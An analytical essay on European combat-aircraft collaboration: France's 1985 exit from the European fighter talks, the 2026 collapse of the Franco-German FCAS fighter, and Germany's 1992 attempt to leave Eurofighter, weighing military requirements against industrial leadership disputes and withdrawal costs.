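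But the British position was less firm than Hall's reply implies. In February 1985, the vice chief of the defense staff, Air Chief Marshal Peter Harding, had said that the RAF could probably "live with" an aircraft of 9.5 to 9.75 tonnes. Heseltine's draft paper for Thatcher described the fighter as highly desirable rather than essential, and argued that a successful collaboration would justify some loss of capability. After the air staff objected, the final version stated that the RAF needed a new fighter but kept the argument for sacrificing some capability. It also suggested that a quarter of a tonne might not be decisive for the French.

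### The case for a dispute over industry

The French figure for thrust matched the new engine that SNECMA was planning for the ACX, Dassault's national fighter. In November 1983, the other four countries' minimum was 7 tonnes per engine, which was already the upper limit for the SNECMA engine. France could not accept more thrust without giving up that engine or enlarging it. The French figures for weight and wing area would also have produced an aircraft much like the ACX.

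Dassault withheld its technical data until it had the lead, which suggests that leadership mattered more to it than the figures. The French government supported Dassault by asking for a French technical director. As the two sides came closer on thrust in July 1985, the French representative questioned the work-shares. If thrust had been the main obstacle, progress on it should have made the rest easier to agree on.

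But the British also had industrial aims. In May 1985, the cabinet's defense committee asked for every effort to secure the front fuselage and the high-pressure turbine for British companies, and leadership on the engine for Rolls-Royce. The turbine is one of the hottest and most demanding parts of an engine, so the work would bring valuable skills as well as hours. The committee also wanted the program's headquarters in Britain, or compensating concessions if it went to West Germany. The committee did not make British leadership a condition of joining, and it was ready to accept equal shares, which France was not clearly willing to do.

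Britain also had commercial reasons for its requirements, so its high thrust figure is evidence of an industrial motive if France's low one is. Rolls-Royce had argued for about 93 kilonewtons of thrust, with room to grow to 100, so that its engine could compete with an American one. The defense ministry's sales organization warned that a smaller aircraft would be harder to export. When the chiefs of the British army and navy complained that the fighter had bypassed the usual procedures, they partly blamed "the industrial lobby".

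The specification largely determined which companies could lead. A small aircraft with a less powerful engine would have suited Dassault's and SNECMA's existing designs. A larger one would have favored Rolls-Royce and deprived Dassault of its head start. A French official could sincerely prefer the smaller aircraft while knowing that it would help Dassault. Different requirements probably explain why the talks were so difficult in 1984, but the dispute over leadership better explains why they still failed in July 1985, when the technical compromise on offer was fairly close to what both sides had said they could accept.

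DeVore and Weiss's account would undermine this conclusion. Citing a 1992 book, they write that France's partners had agreed to make Dassault the prime contractor, though West Germany did so reluctantly. If so, France left after winning the leadership dispute, and the requirements must have mattered more. The British files make a firm agreement unlikely. In May the cabinet committee was trying to prevent France from leading work on the airframe, and in June the other four countries were still asking for an equal partnership. One of the four may have made an informal offer, but Ritchie does not mention it.

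### The claim that France demanded 46 percent

Popular accounts, including EurAsian Times' *France Is An Unreliable Partner?* and BoltFlight's *France’s Pattern of Defense Withdrawal*, often say that France demanded 46 percent of the program. Ritchie's account of the negotiations does not include that figure. Hernu had seemed to accept a division that would have given Britain, West Germany and France 24.5 percent each and left 26.5 percent for Italy and Spain. The French representative later questioned this division and may have wanted a larger share, but Ritchie does not say how large.

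Raymond Lygo, the head of British Aerospace, had expected since March that Dassault would insist on a disproportionately large share. A French negotiator may have asked for 46 percent at some stage, perhaps by counting expected exports, but there is little reason to treat that number as France's settled condition for staying. Reported figures for Dassault's demands in the later program with Airbus also vary, from 80 percent in Defense-Aerospace's headline to 51 percent in SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025).

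### Do companies or governments decide?

Mitterrand wanted a European fighter and did not get one, so the wishes of heads of government cannot by themselves explain the outcome. Moravcsik emphasizes domestic interests. He argues that military reasons for building weapons at home are rarely decisive, and that disputes over which companies may continue to design weapons have blocked more large European projects than anything else. He also wrote *Armaments Among Allies*, a study of European weapons collaboration between 1975 and 1985. DeVore and Weiss class it as a liberal explanation, meaning one in which a state's policy follows the preferences of its most powerful domestic groups.

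DeVore and Weiss object that such an explanation does not easily explain why the most powerful groups sometimes lost. They compare French and British decisions on combat aircraft since the 1960s and attribute the difference to how each country organizes its economy. In France, close relationships between officials and executives let large contractors veto collaboration they dislike. In Britain, companies have weaker ties to the state, so the government can impose a joint project even when they lobby for a national design.

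In the 1960s, before the European fighter, Britain and France planned a swing-wing aircraft together. France left the project when Dassault had a rival aircraft, the Mirage G, but the French air force did not get that aircraft either. Dassault and the procurement agency replaced it with the smaller and simpler Mirage F1. A former air force chief complained that procurement usually served to support industry rather than provide useful weapons.

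The evidence cited for 1985 concerns Émile Blanc, the French armaments director, who had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault. On August 2, Blanc asked Hernu for permission to withdraw, and Hernu, who trusted his judgment, agreed. From 1986 to 1989, Blanc was managing director of SNECMA, whose engine had been part of the dispute. This does not prove that he acted for the companies. He may have agreed with their engineers, and a close network would also produce such agreement.

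The British half of the comparison is weaker for this program. Heseltine preferred a five-nation aircraft but did not impose that preference on industry. British Aerospace was content with a four-nation program without France, and got one with the support of the RAF and several ministers.

Antonio Calcara widens the comparison to Britain, France, Italy and Germany. He examines whether two conditions affected their decisions to join or leave the fighter program: relations between the state and its arms companies, and the size of the national defense market. A large home market gives a company a better chance of surviving without partners, and close relations help it persuade the government to let it try. Neither condition seems sufficient by itself. According to Moravcsik's figures for 1985 to 1989, France bought about 80 percent of its major weapons from domestic programs, Britain 75 percent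 and West Germany 45 percent. Britain stayed in the fighter program even though it was almost as self-reliant as France.

Köhler uses the same approach as DeVore and Weiss to explain mergers between arms companies and, like them, finds that national institutions matter more than governments' preferences. But governments can also shape companies' interests. In *Capturing Fortress Europe*, the economist Ethan Kapstein argues that the United States designed its F-35 fighter program to give companies in partner countries work, so that they would have a reason to support the aircraft at home. A government that distributes work also creates the lobby it later has to deal with, so it may be misleading to ask whether companies or governments decide.

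### Telling the two kinds of dispute apart

An outsider seldom sees the confidential papers while a dispute is going on, but some signs are visible early.

| What to check | Suggests a real requirement | Suggests a dispute over industry |
|---|---|---|
| When the demand first appeared | The armed forces recorded it before the talks | It is new, or returns after the partners set it aside |
| Where the figure comes from | A mission, a threat or a ship's limits | An engine or airframe already in development at home |
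| Who defends it | The service that will use the weapon | The manufacturer, while the service would accept something else |
| How the companies work | They share data and test the figures together | One withholds data and offers only its own design |
| What happens when the gap narrows | Other issues become easier to settle | The argument moves to leadership and work-share |

No single sign is conclusive. The French carrier requirement reflected real limits of the *Foch*, although the navy would reportedly have preferred the American F-18. The navy therefore did need a new aircraft, but the insistence that it be French came from outside the navy.

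The aircraft a country builds after leaving a joint program is limited evidence of why it left. France built a smaller fighter, as expected if it had always needed one, but it would probably have done the same if its main aim had been to save Dassault's design. The collapse of the later program between Dassault and Airbus is similarly hard to explain. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that many blame Dassault's demand to lead, but adds that the countries' military requirements differed anyway.

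A better test is to separate the two issues in an offer. The other four countries could have offered France a choice between leading the heavier aircraft and having an equal role in building the lighter one. France would have preferred the lighter aircraft if it cared mainly about the requirement, and the lead if it cared mainly about its industry. Ritchie's account contains no such offer to France. Nor did anyone ask Britain whether it would accept the lighter aircraft in return for Rolls-Royce leading the engine.

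## The end of the joint Franco-German fighter in 2026

France led its next fighter project with Germany from the start. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS, or SCAF in French) in July 2017 to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040. Spain joined in 2019. In June 2026, Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz abandoned the joint fighter before the companies had built a flying demonstrator.

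### The program's parts and its money

The fighter was part of a larger system in which drones would fly with it and a secure data network, the "combat cloud", would connect them all. The partners divided development into seven "pillars": the fighter, its engine, the drones, the cloud, simulation, sensors and stealth. Dassault led work on the fighter, and Airbus, representing German and Spanish interests, was its junior partner. According to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article that largely sides with Dassault, Germany had the main responsibility for the drones, the cloud and stealth. Aviation Week's *Europe's Future Fighter Shifts From Deadlock To Divorce* (2026) reports that the French company Safran and the German company MTU formed a joint venture for the engine.

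Estimates put the whole program at €100 billion, but the partners committed only about €3.4 billion. The French Senate (2020) recorded a first contract of €65 million for a concept study and a second of €155 million for phase 1A, the first stage of work on a demonstrator. The French Dispatch reports another €3.2 billion for phase 1B, signed at the end of 2022.

A French government figure makes the sum for phase 1B plausible. Defense Minister Catherine Vautrin told the French Senate on June 10, 2026, that France had invested €2.5 billion over eight years, half in purely national work and half in partnerships. The partnership half, about €1.25 billion, is close to a third of €3.4 billion, which is €1.1 billion. Vautrin did not break the amount down by phase.

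FCAS followed a failed project with Britain. In 2014, the two countries commissioned a €150 million study of a combat drone, but, according to the French Senate, Britain in particular found the manufacturers' proposals too expensive for a drone alone. France then turned to Germany, and Britain, which was leaving the European Union, announced its own fighter, the Tempest, in July 2018. The Tempest became the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain, Italy and Japan have run together since December 2022. For most of the life of FCAS, Germany therefore had another program it might turn to.

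### What it meant to lead the fighter

The companies had agreed that Dassault would lead the fighter, but they disagreed about how much authority that gave it. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted the final decision on specifications and suppliers, while Airbus wanted the partners to decide as equals. In March 2026, Zonebourse's *Paris et Berlin tentent de relancer le programme de chasseur européen FCAS* (2026) described the same conflict over the next phase, which was to produce the demonstrator.

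Spain's entry had made the problem harder. With three states in the program, Dassault accepted a third of the work on the fighter, while Airbus represented the other two states. Trappier told French senators in March 2021 that this had fundamentally changed who was in charge. When the companies disagreed, the matter went to the three national procurement agencies, so Dassault could not settle the dispute by itself, although it was the lead contractor and responsible for the result. The French Dispatch concludes that Dassault's junior partner could outvote it. This slightly overstates the problem, because the agencies answered to their governments, and Spain could have sided with France.

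The companies also disagreed about intellectual property. Ingo Gerhartz, then head of the German air force, wanted companies to share their rights so that every partner could later develop its own aircraft. Trappier asked how Dassault would be protected from competitors if it handed over its existing knowledge and the program ended two years later. Michael Schoellhorn, who runs Airbus's defense business, complained that Dassault wanted to supply "black boxes", parts whose workings it would not disclose, and to reduce Airbus to a supplier. But The French Dispatch says that Airbus and Germany had themselves demanded the final say over the flight controls, cockpit and stealth. If that is accurate, they wanted control over some of the most valuable parts of an aircraft whose development Dassault was supposed to lead.

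A contract can protect what each company brings to a program and still let all of them use what they develop together, but on a fighter the two are hard to separate. The new aircraft's flight-control software would probably have built on what Dassault had learned from the Rafale, and a partner that could read and alter that software would have learned much of it too. But without rights to the results, Germany, which was paying for development, could have needed Dassault's permission for every major upgrade. Each side was protecting itself in case the partnership ended, and this made the partnership harder to sustain.

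### Merz's argument from requirements

On February 18, 2026, Merz gave a different reason to doubt the program, saying on a German podcast that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from a carrier, while the German military currently needed neither. According to Space Daily's *Germany does not need same fighter jets as France*, he asked whether the partners had the strength and will to build two aircraft for two sets of requirements, or only one. He said that Germany could not continue without an answer, and that other European countries were ready to work with it.

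Macron's office replied that the three countries' military needs had not changed and had included French nuclear deterrence from the outset (Space Daily, *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'*, 2026). Trappier saw the problem as industrial. A commentary quoted in *Revisiting the Franco-German Fighter Jet Project* (Dayras, 2026) says Trappier had held for years that a company responsible for an aircraft must also have the power to make decisions about it, and that constant compromise between companies and states cannot produce a combat aircraft. Dayras, a retired French admiral, adds that every partner had known about the carrier and the nuclear mission from the beginning.

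The German and French requirements did conflict. Germany wanted an air superiority fighter with long range and a large internal bay for bigger missiles, which meant a large airframe and more thrust. France needed the fighter to fit on the new aircraft carrier it had approved. As in 1985, the need to operate from a carrier limited the size of an aircraft that France's partner wanted to be larger. Aviation Week notes that Dassault's and Airbus's drawings of the fighter had differed throughout the program.

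But Merz raised the difference publicly only after the companies had been deadlocked for months. His own defense minister, Boris Pistorius, later attributed the failure largely to industrial tensions. Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury linked the timing to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He said the partners had compromised when the program began to get a product at minimum cost, but specifications became more important after the invasion. His explanation is plausible, and the requirements might eventually have divided the partners even if the companies had agreed. But the immediate obstacle in 2026 was the companies' failure to agree on terms for the next phase.

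### Two fighters on one network

The day after Merz's podcast, Faury said that Airbus would support building two fighters if its customers asked for them, and that a deadlock over one pillar should not endanger the rest. France and Germany would each get an aircraft suited to its own needs. Both aircraft would use the same combat cloud, so a French fighter could pass a target to a German one or to a drone. This went further than building national variants of one fighter, since the partners would share data standards and communications but no airframe.

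According to natoaktual.cz, Macron objected that Europeans needed standardization and a common model, and questioned whether several types of aircraft were the best use of taxpayers' money. Chatham House also expects two aircraft to cancel out a significant part of the savings from collaboration (*The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead*, 2026).

The square-root rule for joint development costs gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose developing a fighter alone would cost any one of the three countries 100, and that Germany and Spain stay together while France builds its own.

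| | Share of one joint fighter | Share with two fighters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 57.7 | 100 | 73% |
| Germany | 57.7 | 70.7 | 22% |
| Spain | 57.7 | 70.7 | 22% |
| All three | 173.2 | 241.4 | 39% |

The rule is only approximate, and a long-range German aircraft might cost more than a French one. But France's increase would probably still be much larger than Germany's, because only France loses all its partners. This may help explain why Germany was the first to suggest two aircraft and why Macron kept defending a single one.

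### The announcement

Trappier stopped negotiating with Airbus over the fighter in April. Macron and Merz discussed the program at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. Two German officials disclosed the decision to drop the joint fighter on June 8 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Merz confirmed it two days later at the Berlin air show, where Dassault and Airbus had presented their partnership in 2018.

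The governments described the decision differently. Merz called it a conclusion he and Macron had reached together. Vautrin told the French Senate that France had "taken note" of Germany's wish to end the project. An official in Macron's office said the German authorities thought they could not pressure the companies any further, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Germany therefore seems to have made the decision, and France seems to have accepted it when little of the project could still be saved.

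The French Dispatch accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing the break while publicly blaming France. Pistorius said in June that his government had been talking to other possible partners for months, and eight German companies presented themselves at the air show as "Team 6 Gen", ready to develop a fighter. These preparations show that Germany wanted an alternative, but they do not establish when it decided to take one, because a government in a deadlocked program has good reason to look for alternatives even if it hopes to stay.

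The program's timetable made it easier for Germany to leave. Funding for the current phase was due to run out in September and the next phase was to begin in October, so Germany could leave by not agreeing to the new phase, much as France had done in Turin in 1985. Companies asked for temporary funding to keep their teams together. MTU had about 350 people working on the program, and Airbus had about twice as many.

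### What survived

The governments kept the combat cloud. A German official described it as the core of a continuing "European system of systems", according to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*, and Vautrin said that France and Germany would keep working together on connectivity. Rinke's European source called the plan to keep the name FCAS for the remaining systems a face-saving solution. Keeping the name would let Macron give up the fighter without declaring the whole project over.

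Some work may well continue under that name. The German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz plans to begin test flights in 2027 of communications equipment that could carry the cloud's data, and MTU and Safran said they were open to preserving their engine partnership. These are company plans, and neither requires France and Germany to agree on a common network. Trappier told French senators on July 1 that "a cloud is water vapour". Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026) reports that he doubted the shared network would survive Germany's wish for its own satellite constellation. He was not a neutral judge, but a shared network requires the two states to agree on data formats, encryption and access, and their aircraft will now come from separate programs.

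The quarrel also spread to the Eurodrone, a surveillance drone project that did not depend on the fighter. Dassault supplies the drone's flight controls, and Trappier said Airbus had told Dassault to leave the program. France had already cut its funding to buy the drone in April, which reduced Dassault's share of the work.

### France, Germany and Spain since June

France had the clearest path to a new fighter. In October 2026, Ruitenberg reported in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) that France would develop its next fighter domestically. Dassault would build the aircraft, Safran the engine and the French company Thales the main electronics. Vautrin claimed that almost all the money France had spent would help with this aircraft. That is easy to believe of the half spent on national work, but the value of the half spent on joint work depends partly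 on what France is allowed to do with results it shares with Airbus.

The main doubt is how to pay for a new fighter. Trappier told the senators that Dassault could not finance one alone. He was open to a partner from outside Europe, but still only if France clearly led, even though France would need the partner's money. If a new fighter proved too expensive, he suggested a "Super-Rafale", the planned F5 version of the existing aircraft.

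Germany has not tried to build a fighter alone. According to dpa's *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026), Pistorius said in November that German industry could not manage it. He said either Germany could join GCAP or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s. He expected a decision by the end of March 2027.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Germany a role in GCAP in October. By the square-root rule, each of four equal partners would pay 50, less than Germany's 57.7 in FCAS, and the three existing members would save money too. But GCAP is already well advanced. Its partners placed a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026 and want the aircraft in service from 2035. If a new member asked for a different aircraft, the delay could cost the existing partners more than the new member contributed.

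At a press conference with the British defense secretary, Wes Streeting, Pistorius acknowledged that the three countries had spent five years reaching their agreement and that nobody had another five to spend discussing German entry, as ABC Color's *Alemania espera saber en próximas semanas si cooperará en avión de combate* (2026) reports. Streeting wanted a joint discussion first to find out whether Germany's requirements matched those of the others.

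The terms of entry are also in dispute. UA.News' *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP* cites a Financial Times report that Italy wanted to limit Germany to observer status, with no part in designing the aircraft. Italy called the report misleading and said that observer status would be a first step toward full membership. This is plausible, since an observer could examine the program before either side committed itself. But an observer has little influence over a requirement that becomes harder to change every month. UA.News' *Defense Minister Pistorius cautious about Germany joining GCAP* cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt of fears that the GCAP partners saw Germany mainly as a source of money.

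The German defense ministry and German industry reportedly prefer to work with Sweden. German media have named a further development of the Gripen fighter, made by the Swedish company Saab, as a possible second option, though the cost has raised concerns. Germany would have more influence in a project with Sweden, but Sweden has wanted a more modest aircraft, so the two might again disagree over requirements. In Rome on November 30, Merz called GCAP one of two alternatives under consideration and agreed with the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that their defense ministers would soon consult industry, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026).

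Spain has fewer choices. In June, its companies joined German ones in asking for continued funding (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Aviation Week expected the two countries to stay together and look for another major partner. Spain may also need carrier aircraft, because it has decided against the American F-35B, according to UNIAN's *Франція та Німеччина не змогли домовитися про створення власного винищувача FCAS* (2026). If so, a purely German requirement might not suit Spain either.

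### Why knowing about 1985 did not prevent it

The governments remembered the earlier failure. In *2040, l'odyssée du SCAF*, the French senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020) described FCAS as indispensable for all three air forces, and the Senate's summary of their report warned against repeating the mistakes of earlier joint programs. The founders had corrected one of those mistakes by giving France the lead on the fighter, which its partners had refused to do in 1985. In return, Germany got the lead on other parts of the system.

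That bargain had two weaknesses. The fighter was by far the largest item in the budget and taught a company the most about designing combat aircraft, so leading the work on the cloud or the drones did little to make up for Airbus not leading the fighter. When Spain joined, the partners also moved to equal thirds without settling how much authority the leader retained, so the agreement supported both Dassault when it cited its title as leader and Airbus when it cited the shares.

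The partners could have written down which decisions Dassault was free to make alone, which required agreement, and who would break a tie within a fixed time. They could also have agreed in advance what each company would be allowed to do with the other's technology if the program ended. Trappier's question about cancellation was reasonable, and an early answer would have made it safer for Dassault to share its knowledge. Trying to settle these terms in 2017 or 2019 might have ended the program before it began, but at a much lower cost.

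The senators instead recommended that the governments make the program irreversible by mid-2021, before political support weakened. The companies did not get the phase 1B contract until the end of 2022, and it covered only that phase. A longer commitment would have made leaving more expensive, but it would not have settled who chose the suppliers or whether the aircraft had to fit on a carrier.

Politicians also seem to have overestimated their influence over the companies. Dassault is tiny compared with Airbus and depends almost entirely on the French government, yet it accepts no interference, according to ntv's *An Dassault beißt sich nicht nur Merz die Zähne aus* (2026). No other French company could build the country's next fighter, so France could not credibly threaten to give the work to someone else. Chatham House concludes that governments have few ways to make a company cooperate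 when it prefers to work alone. France could have refused to pay, but that would have risked the industry that the program was partly meant to preserve.

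## Withdrawal costs: Germany's attempt to leave Eurofighter

Germany tried to leave Eurofighter in 1992, in the middle of a development phase it had agreed to help pay for. By contrast, when it gave up the joint fighter with France in 2026, it was between two phases and had not yet promised any money for the next one. Even before 1992, German worries about cost and risk had led to a four-year quarrel with Britain over Eurofighter's radar.

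### The radar dispute

A fighter's radar determines how far away it can find and identify other aircraft. The British wanted a very capable one, despite their experience with the Foxhunter radar for the fighter version of the Tornado, which had arrived late and well over budget. The Germans preferred a cheaper, less ambitious one. Ritchie recounts that they had already chosen an American radar, the Hughes APG-65, for their older Phantom fighters. Long before the four countries had finished choosing a radar for the new fighter, the German government promised the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that it would have some commonality with the Phantom's.

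Two groups of companies competed to supply the radar. Ferranti of Britain led the group offering the ECR-90, a development of its Sea Harrier radar. AEG of Germany led the other, which included the British company GEC and offered the MSD-2000, a development of the APG-65. In September 1987, officials found that Germany and Spain wanted a shorter detection range than Britain and Italy, despite the work on a common requirement. The four countries then agreed on a single figure, but Germany withdrew its agreement, and the companies had to bid again.

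NEFMA, the governments' agency, concluded in 1989 that only the ECR-90 met the requirement. British officials found that the two radars would cost about the same, and a study Britain and Germany had commissioned together found comparable technical risks. Germany's stronger argument was about Ferranti itself. The German company MBB had to fit the radar into the aircraft, so a late delivery would hurt Germany most. Each group had accepted liability for about 13 percent of the costs that a delay would cause elsewhere in the program. Germany's armaments director, Wolfgang Ruppelt, wanted someone to cover the rest of the German risk, which he put at 100 million marks in June 1989 and 220 million in August.

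Ferranti offered Germany a larger indemnity, and George Younger, the British defense secretary, was sure the company could pay. In September, Ferranti disclosed losses of £215 million after a fraud at an American firm it had bought, so the Germans had been right to be cautious. They wanted a guarantee from the British government, but the Treasury would not accept one, and a guarantee would have meant backing one British company against another. Ferranti and AEG then proposed a hybrid of their two radars. The German defense minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, rejected it because it would take nine months longer and cost another 100 million marks. By December, both governments were considering separate radars.

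In January 1990, GEC bought Ferranti's defense systems business for £310 million, which made a solvent company responsible for the ECR-90 radar. Tom King, Younger's successor, offered Stoltenberg a side letter to the development memorandum of understanding. Under it, Britain would pay up to 200 million marks of any extra costs that a late or faulty radar caused MBB, and GEC would reimburse Britain. The governments signed the letter in May. Hansard (1990), the official record of the British parliament, puts the radar's development contract at about £300 million, with a third of the work going to Britain and a third to Germany.

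Germany had threatened to fit its own radar, not to leave, so the indemnity may not be the reason it stayed in the program. But Stoltenberg had told King that without a decision within two or three weeks, opponents in several parties, including his own, might get the whole aircraft canceled before that year's elections. King told Thatcher that the deal would "tie the Germans in". The concession cost the governments little, because the companies best able to prevent a delay would pay for it.

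### What a departing state had to pay

Britain, Germany and Italy signed the memorandum of understanding for development in May 1988, and Spain signed in November. The agreement did not commit them to production, which they would decide on later. Its withdrawal terms were probably similar to the proposed terms Younger had summarized, because the British cabinet's defense committee approved his memorandum less than four weeks before the first signatures.

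A state that left the program had to pay for winding down the work at its own companies. If the others continued, it also had to pay to transfer the means of production to them, if they wanted it, and cover other costs of keeping the program going. In that case it had to give three months' notice and keep paying its share during that time. Its liability could not exceed its declared share of the development cost, which for Britain was a little under £1.8 billion. The partners had to negotiate the cheapest way of settling the debt. If the program ended because one state left, that state did not have to refund the money the others had wasted.

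Younger's officials estimated what withdrawal would cost Britain on two possible dates:

| Cost to Britain (£ million, 1986/87 prices) | Mid-1991 | Late 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent in any case | 270 | 520 |
| All partners agree to end the program | 160 | 180 |
| Britain leaves and the program then ends | 200 | 230 |
| Britain leaves and the others continue | 350 | 380 |

These sums include cancellation charges from the two main contractors, which American programs call termination liability. Leaving in late 1992 would have cost about twice as much if the other partners continued as if everyone agreed to stop. A state that wanted to leave therefore had good reason to persuade its partners to abandon the aircraft too.

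By this estimate, leaving was still much cheaper than staying. Britain expected to have spent £520 million by late 1992, so it would then have nearly £1.3 billion of development costs left to pay if it stayed, compared with £380 million if it left. But the officials called the £380 million a rough figure, because a precise one would have required a quotation from industry based on "highly controversial assumptions". A departing state knew only the upper limit, which was to pay as much as if it had stayed and get no aircraft. Younger saw an advantage in these terms because they would also discourage Britain's partners from leaving.

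Germany had the same 33 percent share as Britain. In July 1992, the British government said Germany still owed about £1 billion for development and had promised to pay it. That was more than twice the British estimate for leaving, although inflation since 1987 accounts for part of the difference.

### Reunification and the Soviet collapse

The air forces had written the requirement for a war against the Soviet Union. By 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Germany was paying for reunification. The Christian Science Monitor's *Euro-Fighter Project Grounded by Peace* reports that 84 percent of Germans opposed the aircraft. Volker Rühe, the new defense minister, thought it was too expensive and more capable than Germany now needed. His spokesman said it would be "oversized" even at a lower price. At the end of June, the governing parties voted against joining production.

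The German air force did not share this view. According to a British member of parliament quoted in Hansard, the chiefs of staff of all four countries had reaffirmed in March that the fighter was needed. German industry did not want to leave either, which makes this dispute quite different from France's exit in 1985. Rühe had no German airframe or engine to promote, and his proposal threatened the work of German companies. He probably meant what he said about the requirement, and a minister may reasonably conclude that a threat has shrunk before his air force does. But he had few allies at home who would gain from his success.

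### From withdrawal to "Eurofighter 2000"

In London on July 6, 1992, Rühe told his British counterpart, Malcolm Rifkind, that Germany would not produce the European fighter and would like to develop a completely new aircraft. Rifkind reported this to Parliament the next day (Hansard 1992) and said he did not dispute Germany's legal right to withdraw from production. He objected that the partners had already invested about £5 billion, and that Germany admitted it needed a new fighter by around 2000 but did not know where it would get one.

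He also argued that a smaller version would need a new airframe, engine and equipment, and that it would add at least 20 percent to the price and delay the aircraft by up to eight years. A week earlier he had said the delay would be up to five years (Hansard, 1992), so these were probably rough figures. Britain also had an interest in making the alternative look bad. Still, Rühe had no costed design with which to rebut these estimates.

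In a written answer in Hansard (1992), the British procurement minister, Jonathan Aitken, said that the American F-22 might cost three times as much as the European fighter, and that the American F-16 and the Swedish Gripen were cheaper but much less capable. Rühe wanted a less capable aircraft, so the F-16 and the Gripen might have suited him better than Aitken's comparison suggests. He asked instead for a new design, which required Germany to pay for development twice.

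He also failed to get the support he had expected from Italy and Spain. On June 30, Rifkind said he hoped the remaining three partners could continue without Germany if necessary (Hansard, 1992). Aitken later said that Britain could technically finish the aircraft alone, though at a cost (Hansard, *European fighter aircraft*). In August, the four governments commissioned one study of how industry could reduce the price and another, by their chiefs of staff, of what the aircraft still needed to do. Both were complete by late November, and Rifkind said the first had found significant savings (Hansard, 1992).

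The four ministers reached a deal in Brussels in December. The aircraft, soon renamed Eurofighter 2000, would keep essentially the same airframe and engines, but each country could leave out equipment it did not want. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans' $35-Billion Fighter Jet Is Back on the Runway* reports that the price of the basic version fell from $85 million to about $57 million. Removing advanced electronics and weapons accounted for part of the saving. Germany committed only to development, with a review of production in 1995. Britain and Italy could receive their aircraft in 2000 and the others later. The newspaper attributes Rühe's retreat to pressure from German companies and from Chancellor Kohl, who reportedly worried about 20,000 jobs.

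Four senior officials lost their posts over the retreat. Eisenhammer (1992) reports in *Heads roll as Germany tries to save face over European fighter* that Rühe's ministry removed Hans-Jürgen Weiss and Siegfried Hofmann in October for not telling him clearly how hard it would be to leave the development contracts. Wolfgang Burr and Joachim Heyden, the two most senior procurement officials, then had to take early retirement for obstructing his efforts.

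The accusation against Weiss and Hofmann is hard to reconcile with the British record. By July 7, Germany had told Britain that it would pay what it owed for development, so someone in the ministry understood the obligation. Rühe may have known about the debt but hoped to negotiate it down, or he may not have seen how much it weakened the case for a second aircraft. He also had a reason to blame his officials, since his partners, his party and his chancellor had resisted the policy.

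### Orders, prices and delay

Germany cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140. Because each country's share of production work depended on its order, German industry stood to lose much of its share, and the government later raised the planned order to 180 to keep about 30 percent of the work.

| | German aircraft | Price per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of December 1992 | 140 | about 90 million marks |
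| German audit office, May 1995 | 140 | up to 170 million marks |
| Agreement with industry, early 1997 | 180 | 125.4 million marks |

The prices may not cover exactly the same things, since the last, which Flight International reports, includes logistics support. Still, the difference is large. Rühe's original plan implied a bill of 12.6 billion marks for 140 aircraft, but 180 aircraft at the 1997 price would cost nearly 23 billion. The additional 40 aircraft account for 5 billion of that. Germany's 180 aircraft were 29 percent of the 620 eventually ordered. With 140, its share would have been 24 percent if the other countries' orders had stayed the same.

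Britain's figures were also too high. Younger's 1988 memorandum assumed that Britain would buy 200 aircraft, but based Britain's work-share on a declared order of 250. By 2011, Britain was buying 160, and the four countries together had contracted for only 472, according to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011).

The 1992 agreement also took a long time to put into legal form. The German defense ministry and industry haggled for months over the cost of the slower schedule and reduced specification, and settled on 375 million marks. Flight International reports that the Bundestag's budget committee twice refused to pay. A critical report by the federal audit office then delayed a fourth memorandum of understanding, which Barrie had expected to be signed on May 19. The Bundestag released the money on June 28, 1995 (Hansard 1995), two and a half years after the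 ministers agreed in Brussels. According to Jeziorski, the new development contract imposed stricter price controls and tied payments to milestones.

The same trouble arose again over production in 1997, when the German manufacturer Dasa said it needed 390 million marks that year and Rühe could offer no more than 100 million. By late May, Dasa was spending a million marks of its own each day to keep production preparations going. Rühe said that he did not want to speculate about cancellation but that "nobody can rule it out". According to Flight International, the other three countries might not have been able to afford to proceed without Germany. Flight Daily News notes that the partners finally ordered 620 aircraft in December 1997.

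Rühe's decision to slow the program delayed it by two years. In 1988, Britain expected the aircraft to enter service in 1998, but it received its first one in 2003, so other problems probably caused more of the delay than his decision did.

### Whether the terms saved the program

The withdrawal terms made a new aircraft less attractive because Germany would have to pay for the old one as well. If developing the new aircraft had cost half the £5 billion already invested in Eurofighter, and Germany had paid a third, its share would have been about £830 million, or £6 million for each of 140 aircraft. Rühe's target of 90 million marks was worth about £37 million at the time, so each aircraft would have had to be built for 16 percent less than the target to cover its share of development. If Germany had been free to stop paying for Eurofighter, it would have saved £1 billion, more than its share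 of the new aircraft's development.

The development cost in this example is a guess, but the example shows why the withdrawal terms could matter so much. A state that has to pay whether it stays or leaves can't count that money as a saving, and the unfinished aircraft looks cheap compared with any new one. The terms probably helped save the development phase.

The withdrawal terms explain much less about why Germany stayed for production. Germany was legally free to leave in 1992 and had made no firm commitment to production before 1997, yet it stayed both times. It still had to replace its Phantoms and had no other fighter ready, and its companies and chancellor wanted the work. The terms also could not make Germany pay promptly or decide quickly, so its partners faced years of uncertainty.

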